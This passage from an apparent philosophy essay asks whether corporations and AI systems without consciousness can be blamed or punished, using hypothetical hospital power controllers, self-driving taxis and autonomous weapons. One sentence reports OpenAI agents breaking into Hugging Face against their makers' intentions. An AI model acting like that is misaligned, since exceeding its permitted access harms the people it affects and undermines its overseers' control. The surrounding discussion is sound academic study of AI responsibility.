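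In Björnsson and Hess's example, a chemicals company called Acme starts making steel additives, and a competitor, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting a river. Acme's first investigation suggests that the charge may be true, and the board votes to accept responsibility. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive assessment of the damage. All of this could happen even if everyone at Acme privately thought the accusation was false. The consultant then discovers that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate, which Björnsson and Hess count as the equivalent of indignation.

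A cynic would say that Acme was only protecting its reputation. Björnsson and Hess reply that the company may have a settled policy of apologising and paying compensation whenever it is at fault, even when this is costly. It may first have adopted the policy to protect its image, but people may also start apologising for selfish reasons and later apologise because they are at fault.

They have more trouble with the objection that guilt has to hurt. They deny this, and add that a company trying to change its values will suffer unwelcome internal conflict, which could satisfy an indignant person as well as pain would. But a badly planned merger also causes unwelcome conflict, and nobody whose river a company had poisoned would accept a merger as a sign of remorse. The conflict seems to matter only because it comes from recognising the wrong.

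Kendy Hess also argues, in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), that companies can be moral agents by Kantian standards without being conscious. She considers three increasingly demanding accounts of Kantian agency and concludes that companies can meet them all. The least demanding requires an agent to act on principles that everyone could follow and to treat humanity as an end in itself. A bank might do this by refusing to sell loans that are profitable only when customers misunderstand them. A stricter account also requires the agent to give itself such principles and to act out of respect for morality. The bank's board could adopt the rule because misleading people is wrong, and the bank could keep to it after regulators stopped checking.

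Kant called respect a feeling, though one that reason produces. Hess therefore needs to separate the part of respect that guides action from the part that someone feels. Björnsson and Hess do the same with guilt, and a critic who thinks respect and guilt must be felt will reject both arguments.

On these accounts, a company can be a moral agent without being good. Joel Bakan, a law professor, has argued that many existing corporations fit the profile of a psychopath. Björnsson and Hess accept that some companies lack the mechanisms they describe. But they point out that a company can acquire a conscience more easily than a psychopath can, by changing its policies and hiring people to enforce them.

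### Whether the company or its people are to blame

Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, gives two arguments against this view. The first is that a mind requires phenomenal consciousness, so a company has no mind of its own. Baddorf draws on philosophers who think that thoughts get their meaning from experience. This theory is disputed, as is Searle's similar view of intention.

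Baddorf's second argument uses David Shoemaker's distinction between three kinds of responsibility. Roughly, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses their character. They are answerable for it if it reflects their judgement about reasons, and accountable for it if it shows poor regard for other people. Baddorf thinks a company cannot be accountable. According to Courtenage's explanation of the argument in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023), holding someone accountable means directing anger at them so that they will "realise what they have done to you", and a company cannot realise this.

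In one sense, a corporation can realise what it has done. Acme's board could learn exactly what had happened to the people living by the river, and the company could change its conduct as a result. Baddorf needs a stronger sense of "realise", in which the wrongdoer feels the weight of what he did. Victims often want that, but a murderer who never feels it is still to blame. Baddorf therefore has to argue that a being without feelings could never have had proper regard for others in the first place, which is close to what Véliz says about caring.

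Others think that talk of corporate guilt is just shorthand. On this view, "Volkswagen knew about the software" means that certain people at Volkswagen knew. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez 2019) describes critics who say that groups have beliefs and intentions only in an "as-if" sense, or that talk of a group's beliefs and intentions is a concise way of referring to its members' attitudes.

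This account works well when a few managers plan a fraud. It works less well for the vote on the chemical plant, because the board's three answers do not summarise anybody's opinion. A defender can say that they summarise a pattern of votes, and that if the plant explodes, the people to blame are the directors who noticed the contradiction and did nothing. That is plausible for a board of three, but in a company of 100,000 people there may be nobody who could have noticed the contradiction.

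Apologies for old wrongs are another difficulty. In 2015 executives of a Mitsubishi company apologised to James Murphy, an American prisoner of war who had worked in its copper mines about seventy years earlier. The executives had not run the mines during the war, so it would be odd to read the apology as a confession of their own guilt. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, uses the case to ask whether companies themselves can have attitudes such as guilt. LeBar notes that on Björnsson and Hess's view, the company itself, and not just its people, must have the relevant properties. The apology is hard to use as evidence for either side, because the company issued it but only the executives could have felt sorry.

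Bhargava and Velasquez think that even if companies can be moral agents, they would almost never be to blame. If the members who brought about a harmful act are responsible for it, the company has an excuse, because it could not refuse to do what they made it do. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he has to commit a crime. If none of the members is responsible, the company's bad intentions are still not enough to make it blameworthy. A Mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding is not a murderer if his toddler shoots the rival first while playing with a gun the child thinks is a toy.

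The second comparison is a fair warning, since a company's intention has to cause the harm in the right way. The first is less convincing, because the neuroscientist interferes with his victim's thinking from outside, while the directors' deliberations are how a company thinks, if it thinks at all. Björnsson and Hess say that events in a person's brain also determine what she does, and that this doesn't excuse her. But a company's directors, unlike her brain cells, are people who could have refused, so blaming the company should never be a reason to stop blaming them.

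### A company with nobody in it

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) points out that companies and some AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively argues that AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible moral agents, as companies can. He treats consciousness as a separate matter, suggesting that an AI system might have a stronger moral status if it ever became conscious.

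Courtenage compares a company's policies, records and voting procedures to the rules, memory and ways of ranking options that a machine can have. A company can define harm in its policies, and a machine can learn a definition from examples. Courtenage also argues that responsibility does not require phenomenal consciousness, because people boycott a company that dumps sewage in a river even though they know the company itself feels nothing. This is weak evidence, since the boycotters may be trying to influence the people who run the company.

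The main objection to the comparison is that a company is full of conscious people. Semler acknowledges that supporters of the consciousness requirement can say consciousness is still necessary because it gives rise to the group's agency. Her own argument does not rely on companies and is meant to apply to agents that contain no consciousness at all. For example, nobody at Acme has to feel guilty about the river, but Björnsson and Hess suggest that the company could hire people with a good practical understanding of guilt. Those people presumably learned about guilt partly by feeling it.

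According to Courtenage, Stephanie Collins thinks that a moral agent needs a felt awareness that it will do wrong. On her account, a company can be responsible because its members can have that awareness, but a machine cannot because it has no members.

Collins's view leaves it unclear how a member's awareness becomes the company's. If only the member is aware of the wrong, it is unclear why the company should be to blame as well. If the company counts as aware because the member's warning reaches the board and can change its decision, then the warning's effect on the decision seems to matter more than how it felt to the person who gave it. A machine could contain a component that gave the same warning in the same circumstances. Collins could answer that the component would not understand the warning, but then the argument would be about whether understanding requires experience, and the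 example of companies would no longer help to settle it.

Suppose Acme gradually replaces its staff with software agents that have no conscious experience but do the same work. They investigate complaints, argue about the company's principles and vote. On Björnsson and Hess's account, Acme could remain a moral agent throughout, provided the software really could do everything the staff did. On Collins's account, Acme would stop being a moral agent once no remaining member could be aware of its wrongs, even if its decisions and its reasons for them stayed the same. That difference seems arbitrary, though someone who thinks software could only imitate moral understanding will say that Acme lost some of its own with every replacement.

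Researchers already study mixed companies of this kind. The University of Oxford's 2025 conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* opened with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy.

If companies can be blameworthy in their own right, then an agent can be blameworthy without having experiences of its own. That would refute the consciousness requirement as Semler states it, but not the weaker requirement that there be experience somewhere in the agent. Every known company meets this weaker requirement, while a machine without experience does not.

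Courtenage also thinks that companies can be responsible and present machines cannot, but he bases this on who controls their goals rather than on whether they can feel. Designers give a machine its goals and its way of choosing between options. He compares this to covert manipulation, in which someone implants desires in another person, who then does what the manipulator wants while believing he is choosing freely. A company is also designed, but its members have wills of their own and can rewrite its goals. Even when a machine rewrites its own code, it follows standards that came from its designers.

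The comparison with manipulation is strongest for version C of the controller, whose engineers chose the value of zero for each death. It is weaker for a system that does what its makers tried to prevent, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. That does not prove that the agents chose freely, since a badly made tool can also act against its maker's intentions. But parents and teachers also shape people's values, and we do not usually excuse adults for that reason. Courtenage accepts that a future machine with a sufficiently general design might be free enough to be responsible, though he does not say how general the design would have to be.

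Bhargava and Velasquez argue that an AI system differs from a company because it does not act through people. They imagine a racist programmer who builds a system for approving mortgages and later gives up his racism. The system goes on rejecting the same applicants, whereas a company whose members had all reformed would start to change its policies. An AI system also has no members, so it cannot be excused on the grounds that they made it do something. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that anyone who thinks a machine can be responsible would do better to argue for this directly than to start with companies.

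## What blaming or punishing a machine could amount to

Philosophers who argue directly that a machine could be to blame usually begin with what people do when they blame someone. Many draw on Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), a lecture about everyday reactions such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you would resent the contempt in a way you would not resent the accident. Resentment responds to the attitude behind an act, such as malice or indifference. Philosophers call this attitude the person's quality of will.

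Strawson distinguishes two ways of talking someone out of resentment. One is to say "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", which shows that this particular act expressed no ill will but leaves him open to resentment for other acts. The other is to say "He's only a child", which is a reason to stop resenting him altogether. People then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. They may fear him, pity him or even love him, but they can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

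After the six deaths, the hospital's engineers would take the objective attitude to any version of the controller. They would read its logs, limit what it could switch off and perhaps replace it. Strawson thinks people can take the same attitude to ordinary adults for a while, as an aid to policy or as a rest from the strain of dealing with them. An airline takes it when it plans its rotas around how often tired pilots make mistakes. So the engineers' attitude does not show that there was nothing to blame.

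The fact that people get angry with machines doesn't prove much either. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Players had to find seven objects, and however many they found, Robovie insisted they had found only five. Many were visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. The experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, so the players were angry with the robot for something people had arranged.

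Strawson argues that resentment goes with a demand for some regard from others, so its target must be able to meet that demand or fail to. Nobody can sensibly demand regard from a rock. Whether people could demand it from a machine without experience depends on what regard consists of.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Some people don't fit neatly on either side of Strawson's contrast. A teenager, or someone in the early stages of dementia, may be a fair target for some kinds of blame but not for others. To account for such cases, David Shoemaker distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, which Baddorf applies to companies. Shoemaker set them out in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and later developed them in a book. Talbert's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016), a review of that book, describes what each kind assesses and the feelings that go with it.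 The examples in the table are new.

| Kind | What people assess | Typical feelings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attributability** | Character: what someone cares about and is committed to | Admiration or disdain | A landlord routinely evicts sick tenants to raise the rent, and people despise his greed |
| **Answerability** | Judgement: how someone weighed the reasons for and against | Approval or disapproval, pride or regret | A surgeon has to explain why she operated instead of waiting |
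| **Accountability** | Regard: how someone takes other people into account | Gratitude or anger | A man reads a friend's diary aloud at a party, and the friend is furious |

Version D of the controller, which can explain why cutting the power is wrong, fares differently on each kind of responsibility. Suppose first that it always picks the cheapest option, whatever explanation it gives. Its conduct then reflects a settled priority, which is at least something like a commitment, and this counts in favour of attributability. But it is hardly answerable. According to Talbert, Shoemaker thinks an answerable agent must be able to say why it did one thing *instead of* another, and to see the facts in favour of the alternative as reasons. A controller that responds only to cost may recite those facts without treating them as reasons.

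If version D has instead paid more on other nights to keep patients alive, it is a much better candidate for answerability, but this one killing reveals less about its character. Shoemaker allows for this, since he thinks that someone who acts on a whim may show a lack of regard for others without showing anything about his character.

Accountability is the hardest of the three for a machine that feels nothing. In Shoemaker's view, to be angry at a wrongdoer is to demand that he take up the victim's point of view and acknowledge what he did, so only a being with empathy is a fitting target. But Talbert reports that this empathy can be either coming to see facts about another person's perspective as reasons or coming to feel what the other person feels. Version D might manage the first, which would meet Shoemaker's condition as stated, although many victims would want the second.

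Talbert doubts that anger always demands a response. People are angry with dedicated torturers who will never listen, and with the dead. If he is right, a machine could be a fitting target of anger even if it could not respond as the victim's family wanted. But the dead could have understood the criticism when they acted, and a machine would need to have had the same ability when it acted.

*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Smith 2012), a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, defends a single, unified kind of responsibility rather than three. On this view, we could not hold a machine responsible in one sense while excusing it in the others.

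### The taxi that ran a man over

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) argues that some AI systems can be to blame in the attributability sense. It compares Travis, a human taxi driver who cares only about profit, with Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal. One night Travis finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive round him, turning back would take too long, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. In the same situation, Tesber draws the same conclusions and does the same thing. If Travis's indifference is enough to make him blameworthy, Tesber's should be enough too, unless only Travis is really indifferent.

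To show that Tesber's indifference is more than a metaphor, Altehenger and colleagues use an account of blame by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, caring about something means wanting it for its own sake. An agent is to blame for an act if the explanation of the act is that the agent wanted something bad for its own sake, or that it lacked a desire for something good. The argument then has three steps:

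1. Tesber can have desires.
2. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
3. The lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.

The first step depends on what a desire is. Arpaly and Schroeder favour a learning-based theory, in which wanting something means having a learning system that treats it as a reward. If Tesber learns by strengthening whatever led to a profit, it wants profit in this sense. Theories that define desires by what they lead an agent to do, or by their function, also imply that Tesber wants profit, but the pleasure-based theories that Semler rejects do not. Altehenger and colleagues respond to the pleasure-based theories by saying that nobody yet knows whether AI systems could have feelings. That response doesn't help with a machine that is stipulated to have no feelings, so the argument needs one of the other theories.

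The second step is true by stipulation. The third is harder, because Tesber lacks countless desires, and lacking most of them explains nothing. Crops can fail because rain did not come, but it makes no sense to say that they failed because aliens did not give every creature eternal life, even though that would also have saved them. The difference is that rain could easily have come. Similarly, engineers could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill. Altehenger and colleagues say that toddlers and dogs, by contrast, are not to blame, because their biology prevents them from having such a sophisticated desire.

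This way of excusing dogs is unconvincing. Suppose a vet invented a cheap implant that gave dogs a desire not to kill people. If a dog without the implant then killed a child, it would be to blame on this view, because it could so easily have had the desire, even though it would be exactly like the dogs we excuse today. For the same reason, a taxi whose goals were permanently burned into a chip might be innocent where Tesber was guilty. How easily someone else could have changed a machine seems a better measure of its engineers' blame than of its own.

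Under this account, version C of the controller is also to blame, because its engineers could easily have given deaths enough weight for it to keep the power on. It is harder to say whether version B is to blame. It could not want to spare the patients unless it could represent them, but its engineers might have added both the representation and the desire in an afternoon.

Altehenger and colleagues' second reply is that even if animals and toddlers were blameworthy, this would be less of a problem than it seems, because so little is involved in blame as they define it. To blame Tesber in their sense is to judge it ruthless and disapprove of what it did. Such blame does not involve anger or license punishment. They think it is still worth having, since it registers a protest, shows what the people who express it value, and may start a conversation about the case among people who had nothing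 to do with it. Blame could do all this even if Tesber were blameless, but it would then be a mistake, like finding a joke funny when it isn't.

Few people who deny that machines can be evil would object to blame of this kind. A wolf can be savage, but people who call it savage do not think it guilty. Calling version C "ruthless" is close to this, because nothing could have led it to see the deaths as a reason. Calling a version D "ruthless" would be a real accusation if it had understood the reason and sometimes acted on it, so quality of will is a good basis for blaming a machine only if the machine is also morally competent. The only detail given about Tesber's competence is that it is indifferent to moral considerations.

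The argument does deal well with the comparison to manipulation, which Courtenage makes and which Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply to all robots. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a man made ruthless by evil neuroscientists is still ruthless, though his history may make it unfair to punish him.

### Wilby's partial agent

Wilby thinks that the machine most likely to be capable of extreme evil is something between a tool and a fully autonomous agent. He starts from a puzzle about people. A child who cannot yet take proper account of others and a sociopath who cannot care about them both appear to lack something that ordinary members of the moral community have. The child's incapacity is an excuse, but the sociopath's seems to make him worse, and people do not usually think that it excuses a murder.

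Wilby's solution is that different acts require different amounts of sympathy. Helping a very vulnerable person may take exceptional sympathy, so someone without it is not to blame for failing to help. Recognising that it is wrong to torture an innocent person takes hardly any. Even a sociopath has enough sympathy to recognise this, so he may have an excuse for being tactless but not for torture.

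A partial agent could be in the same position. Wilby imagines a machine that is good at working out how to achieve its goals, takes some part in ordinary human relationships and has "only a weak capacity for affective empathy". This weakness makes the machine more likely to do something terrible but does not excuse it, because avoiding the worst acts takes so little sympathy. He thinks a fully autonomous machine would be less dangerous because it would be better integrated into human life, and he recommends building machines that can take part in blame, remorse and forgiveness. But integration is a weak safeguard, since many of the people who organised atrocities had friends and families and were well integrated into their societies.

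The main difficulty is that the machine in question feels no sympathy at all. Wilby does not use numbers, but his rule amounts to saying that an agent is to blame for an act only if its sympathy, *s*, is at least as great as the sympathy needed to avoid the act, *t*. For torture, *t* is tiny, so a sociopath with a little sympathy meets the condition. But an agent whose *s* is zero fails it whenever *t* is above zero, however terrible the act. Setting *t* at zero for the worst acts would not help, because ropes and landslides would then meet the condition too.

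Wilby describes the sociopath inconsistently. He first says the sociopath is incapable of *any* sympathetic regard for others, but a page later, in his solution, he says the sociopath has a weak form of it. His argument works only for the second description.

The argument can be repaired. Wilby says that the little sympathy in question is what it takes "to recognise" that torture is harmful. A machine might recognise harm without feeling anything, as version D seems to when it explains why the patients should not die. If recognising the harm is what counts, version D would have no excuse. But the argument would then be about moral understanding rather than weak sympathy, and someone who thinks that such understanding requires feelings will reject it.

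Wilby also uses Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility inconsistently. He first suggests that an AI system that is sensitive to harm and can work out means to ends, but has no ends of its own, could be accountable and answerable, though its acts would not be attributable to it. Later he says that a self-driving car could be answerable but need not be accountable, because its actions did not come from its "deep self". But by his own definitions, acts that reflect an agent's deep self are attributable to it, while accountability concerns regard for others. If the car, unlike the first system, is not sensitive to harm, it might not be accountable, but its lack of a deep self would not be the reason.

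The slip is easy to correct, but doing so reveals a disagreement about attributability. On Wilby's first account, a machine with programmed goals is responsible in every way except attributability. Altehenger and colleagues think attributability is the very kind of responsibility such a machine can have. They count a goal as the machine's own once it guides what the machine does, wherever it came from, while Wilby does not count a goal that someone else programmed. The dispute affects whether a machine could have an evil *character*, since the feelings that go with attributability include contempt and abhorrence. It has little to do with conscious experience, because a conscious being could also have goals that came from someone else.

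### Whether punishment needs suffering

Carissa Véliz holds that a being that feels nothing cannot be punished. The Gradient's essay largely accepts this as a point about the word's meaning, since punishment must harm somebody. But it argues that people could have good reason to do something very similar, which it calls "punishment*", such as disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Whether the difference between punishment and punishment* matters depends on what punishment is for.

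On one view, wrongdoers deserve to suffer, or at least to lose something. Rudy-Hiller, in *It's (almost) all about desert*, thinks the most basic disagreement about moral responsibility is over the role of deserved harm. If the harm has to be suffering, a machine without experience could not receive what it deserved. If frustrating what the wrongdoer wants is enough, a court could harm the controller by making it run up an enormous electricity bill. Whether this would really harm the controller depends on a dispute about well-being, because some theories hold that a life goes badly when its aims fail, whatever it feels like. Even so, the punishment sounds absurd, and most people would say it misses the point of punishing a wrongdoer.

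Even if deserved punishment must involve suffering, this limits only who can be punished, not who can be blamed. A murderer in a coma is still to blame, although nobody can make him suffer.

Deterrence does not require suffering. Suppose the hospital's controller is fined $500 whenever an inspector finds that it has cut power to an occupied ward, and inspectors find one case in ten. The expected fine is $50, which is more than the $42 saving, so a version C that included fines in its costs would leave the ventilators on without having to dread anything. However, the engineers could have got the same result by changing the dollar value it assigned to a death. Governments need to threaten people with penalties partly because nobody can directly adjust how much a person cares about something.

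Deterring a machine also does not show that it was to blame. Strawson describes a critic who objects that the usefulness of punishment is "not even the right sort of basis" for punishment as people understand it. The fine illustrates this objection, because it would deter even a machine that did not understand why killing is wrong.

Of the purposes of blame and punishment, the essay in The Gradient relies most on correction. It points out that human guilt is partly a way of correcting errors. When other people criticize us, we feel guilty and then change how we see similar situations. A robot could have "machine guilt", a state that does the same job without hurting. The robot would need to represent that it had acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and this would have to change how it assessed such acts in future. The essay gives the example of an armed aircraft, flown by an AI system,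 that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its commanders would condemn the attack, and machine guilt would make the system less likely to attack surrendering soldiers again.

On this view, people need the pain of guilt only because humans learn through it. If a robot can learn without that pain, that is preferable. Anyone who still wants the robot to hurt should ask whether the same wish is a good reason for punishing people.

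Machine guilt could make robots safer, but it is only loosely comparable to guilt. A spam filter represents its mistakes, measures how large they are and adjusts itself, and nobody thinks it feels guilty. The robot's state would be more like guilt if the robot recognised the bombing *as a wrong* and did not just register a high error score, but that recognition again takes moral understanding. The essay also acknowledges that engineers could have the robot revise its assessments as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong, without any punishment. If so, correction is a reason to criticise a machine that can learn from criticism, but hardly a reason to punish it. Véliz could accept all of this and still deny that anyone had punished the robot.

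The last purpose is to express condemnation. When a court sentences a soldier for killing prisoners, it tells the victims' families and everyone else that the victims mattered. The Gradient's essay claims that disabling a robot after a war crime could also show that its side took the deaths seriously. The families could receive that message even if the robot did not suffer. But they might well ask what anyone had given up, especially if the army ordered an identical robot the next day. Unlike the forfeit of a deodand, condemnation is an accusation, and it would be false if the robot was not to blame, so people would first have to establish that the robot was a fit target for it.

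Of the four purposes, only desert may require a subject that can suffer. If Véliz is right about the word "punishment", a machine without experience could not be punished, but that would not show it was innocent.

### What a blameworthy machine would be owed

If people can blame a machine, whether they owe it anything in return may depend on two capacities that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take from Rawls. The first, a sense of justice, is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second, a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what would make one's own life go well.

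A machine could have one of these capacities without the other, such as a sense of justice but no conception of its own good. It could work out what it owed to others, so it might be to blame for ignoring those obligations. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that nobody would owe such an agent a justification, because it would have no ends of its own for others to help or hinder. Animals also lack a conception of the good in Rawls's sense, but they have interests, and people owe them compassion. A machine that felt nothing and had no aims for itself would seem to lack even those interests. It would be the exception that Semler describes, a moral agent that nobody could wrong.

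Version D may be a machine of this kind. It keeps the electricity bill down because the hospital wants it to, and nothing in its description suggests that it has any idea of its own good. The hospital could blame it and then delete it without wronging it. The hospital would still have to apportion blame fairly, but it would owe that fairness to the patients' families and to any employee whose share depended on the outcome.

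Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a controller with a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise aims for its own existence would be a person in the political sense, with valid claims on its society, even if it felt nothing. They do not think any present system qualifies, partly because present systems can explain moral principles well but act on them very inconsistently.

The obvious objection is that nothing can be good or bad *for* a being that feels nothing. One reply uses the example of an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care whether she is happy, which suggests that a conception of the good need not be about feelings. But the artist has feelings, so her example does not show that a being without them could have such a conception. A stronger reply is that a liberal state should not settle who counts as a person by choosing one controversial theory of well-being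 over another. That is a good reason for a state to be cautious, but it does not show that deleting a machine would be bad for the machine.

A penalty could set back such a machine's aims, so an undeserved one could wrong it. The machine would be entitled to a fair hearing. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar warn against giving artificial persons the same rights and duties as human beings, because the two would be so different. Artificial persons might need maintenance instead of health care, and they could copy themselves, merge the copies or go back to an earlier saved state. If a controller made a thousand copies of itself on the morning after the deaths, a court would have to decide whether all of them were guilty, and what to do with a backup from the day before the deaths, which had not killed anyone.

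## Who gets the blame when a machine does harm

When a machine does serious harm, there may be nobody, human or artificial, who seems fairly to blame. Philosophers worry more about this than about a thousand copies of one controller, where a court would at least have somebody to accuse. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. It started a debate that is still going on, although the philosopher John Danaher calls the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (The Irish Times, 2023).

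### Machines that outgrow their makers

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. If a machine works as the manual describes, its operator answers for what it does, because the manual gives her control by telling her what to expect. If a candle explodes instead of burning, the manufacturer answers for it. He thinks that learning machines fit neither pattern:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
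2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. So neither of them is responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. Society will not give such machines up.

He concludes that there will be more and more harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower learn by trial and error where people are waiting, but they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor and he misses a meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and it runs into a small child.

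The first premise is plausible, but it leaves open how precisely people have to foresee the harm. Nobody could have predicted which child the robot dog would hit, but its makers could easily have predicted that a robot that experiments with its own gait would sometimes run fast near children, and they could have limited its speed. Someone who throws bricks off a roof is to blame for the injuries even if he doesn't know whom he will hit. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is the one that matters in most real cases.

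If the makers did limit the robot's speed, test it and warn the parents, and it still hurt a child, then perhaps nobody is to blame. But that can happen without a learning machine. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not have to create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

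### Sparrow's killer robots

A gap is more troubling when the machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) discusses the case that The Gradient's essay also uses, in which an AI-flown aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. He argues by elimination:

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if it is possible to hold somebody justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
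2. The candidates are the people who designed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.
3. It is unfair to hold the designers responsible if they warned the army about the risk, or if the weapon made a choice that they could neither predict nor control.
4. It is unfair to hold the officer responsible, because her orders did not determine which targets the weapon chose.
5. It makes no sense to hold the weapon responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.

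Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use weapons that choose their own targets. He bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and why it happened. His argument is about future weapons, and he thinks the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem. An army could require a human to approve every attack, but he expects battles to become too fast for that.

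One reply to premise (4) is that an officer who orders an artillery bombardment accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and she is responsible for the harm they do. Sparrow objects that this treats a "smart" weapon as if it were merely inaccurate, when the reason for buying it is that it chooses its targets well. He is right about the difference, but it does not excuse the officer, because handing the choice of targets to something she cannot control is at least as serious a risk as firing an inaccurate gun.

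Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them but understand too little to be responsible. When they kill civilians, he says, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Most people would blame the commander, partly because he gave guns to children who could not be held responsible for using them. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them to fight. It did not convict him of the killings, so Sparrow could say that a responsibility gap remains for each particular death, but it is much smaller than the one he describes.

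He also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false of people, since a man who hires a killer is to blame for the murder even though the killer could have refused. And in premise (5), the weapon can't be held responsible because it can't be punished. This doesn't follow, since the murderer in a coma is still responsible although he can't be punished.

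In the hospital case, it is easy to blame the people who connected ventilators to version B or set the price of a death at zero in version C. A gap could open with a version D that had always paid to keep patients alive. If its engineers had tested it for years, and nobody had any reason to expect that one night it would put $42 ahead of its patients' lives, then no human is to blame. There is still no gap if version D itself can be to blame. But if the consciousness requirement is true, it can't be, and nobody is to blame for six deaths that look exactly like murder. That is uncomfortable, but it is not evidence against the requirement, because some terrible things may be nobody's fault.

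### Wanting someone to punish

Even people who accept that nobody is at fault may still want someone to pay. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues roughly as follows:

1. When something harms people, they look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves punishment.
2. Robots will cause more and more of the harm that people suffer.
3. Robots are unlikely to meet the conditions for deserving punishment.

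So people will often want to punish somebody and find no suitable target. The argument must also assume that the makers and owners often don't deserve punishment either, which the replies to Matthias and Sparrow dispute.

Compensation cannot close this gap, because an insurer can pay the families of the six patients but cannot give them a culprit. The gap depends on what people want, so it could exist even if retribution is never justified. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite Danaher's warning that the gap could lead to scapegoating and even vigilantism.

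There is some evidence that people would punish the robot itself. *People may punish not blame robots* (2021) describes three studies of a robot that admits to doing wrong. In the two online studies, people seemed more willing to punish a robot without emotions than to blame it. In the third, participants who met the robot in a laboratory wanted to do neither.

### Agreeing to answer for it

Someone could also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that a person could take a socially prestigious office and in return agree to answer for what an autonomous weapon does, even if that agreement is her only connection to its actions.

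Her consent largely removes Sparrow's worry about being unfair to the officer. An officer who knows she will have to answer for a weapon also has a strong reason to refuse an unsafe one. An agreement can oblige her to resign, apologise or pay, but it cannot make her guilty. If a father agrees to go to prison in place of his son, the son still committed the crime. A family that wants the actual wrongdoer held responsible will therefore not be satisfied by the officer's agreement to take the blame.

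In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that armies do not need a volunteer to take the blame, because the chain of command can settle who is responsible. This fits how people at different ranks make different decisions. A general may approve a weapon after poor tests, and a captain may then use it near a village, and each is to blame for their own decision. This approach leaves no one to blame only in cases where everyone in the chain decided well.

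### The machine as scapegoat

All these proposals are ways to find a responsible human being, and Véliz worries that people will stop looking for one. In *Moral zombies* she argues that if we wrongly treat algorithms as moral agents, we let the people who design, commission and audit them "off the hook", which encourages recklessness. Rinesi (2019) is fiercer in *AIs are scapegoats and it's us who end up bleeding*. He thinks companies and armies benefit from talk of robots gone evil because it turns an undertested car or a careless deployment into a difficult philosophical problem, which he calls "money laundering for blood". Matthias now seems to have similar targets in mind, since he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

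The worry is reasonable, but it concerns what happens if people blame a machine by mistake, so it cannot show that blaming a machine is a mistake. If a machine really were to blame, it would still be to blame when its makers found this convenient. Véliz argues separately that blaming a machine is a mistake, relying on her claim that moral understanding requires feeling.

Blaming the machine also need not reduce the blame on anyone else. Suppose a hospital manager hires a surgeon she knows to be dangerous, and he kills a patient through carelessness. Both are to blame, and his guilt does not reduce hers. But if a court orders two defendants to split a payment of $10 million, each pays less than one would have paid alone. People who think that blaming a machine must excuse its makers may be assuming that blame is divided in the same way.

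Even so, people might divide it in practice, whatever they ought to do. Whether they do is a question for experiments.

### How people judge machines

For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. Each survey had 78 comparisons, one for every pair of 13 characters. The characters included a baby, an adult man, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Some surveys asked which of the two was more capable of something, such as feeling pain. Others asked for a personal judgement, such as which would deserve more punishment for causing a death.

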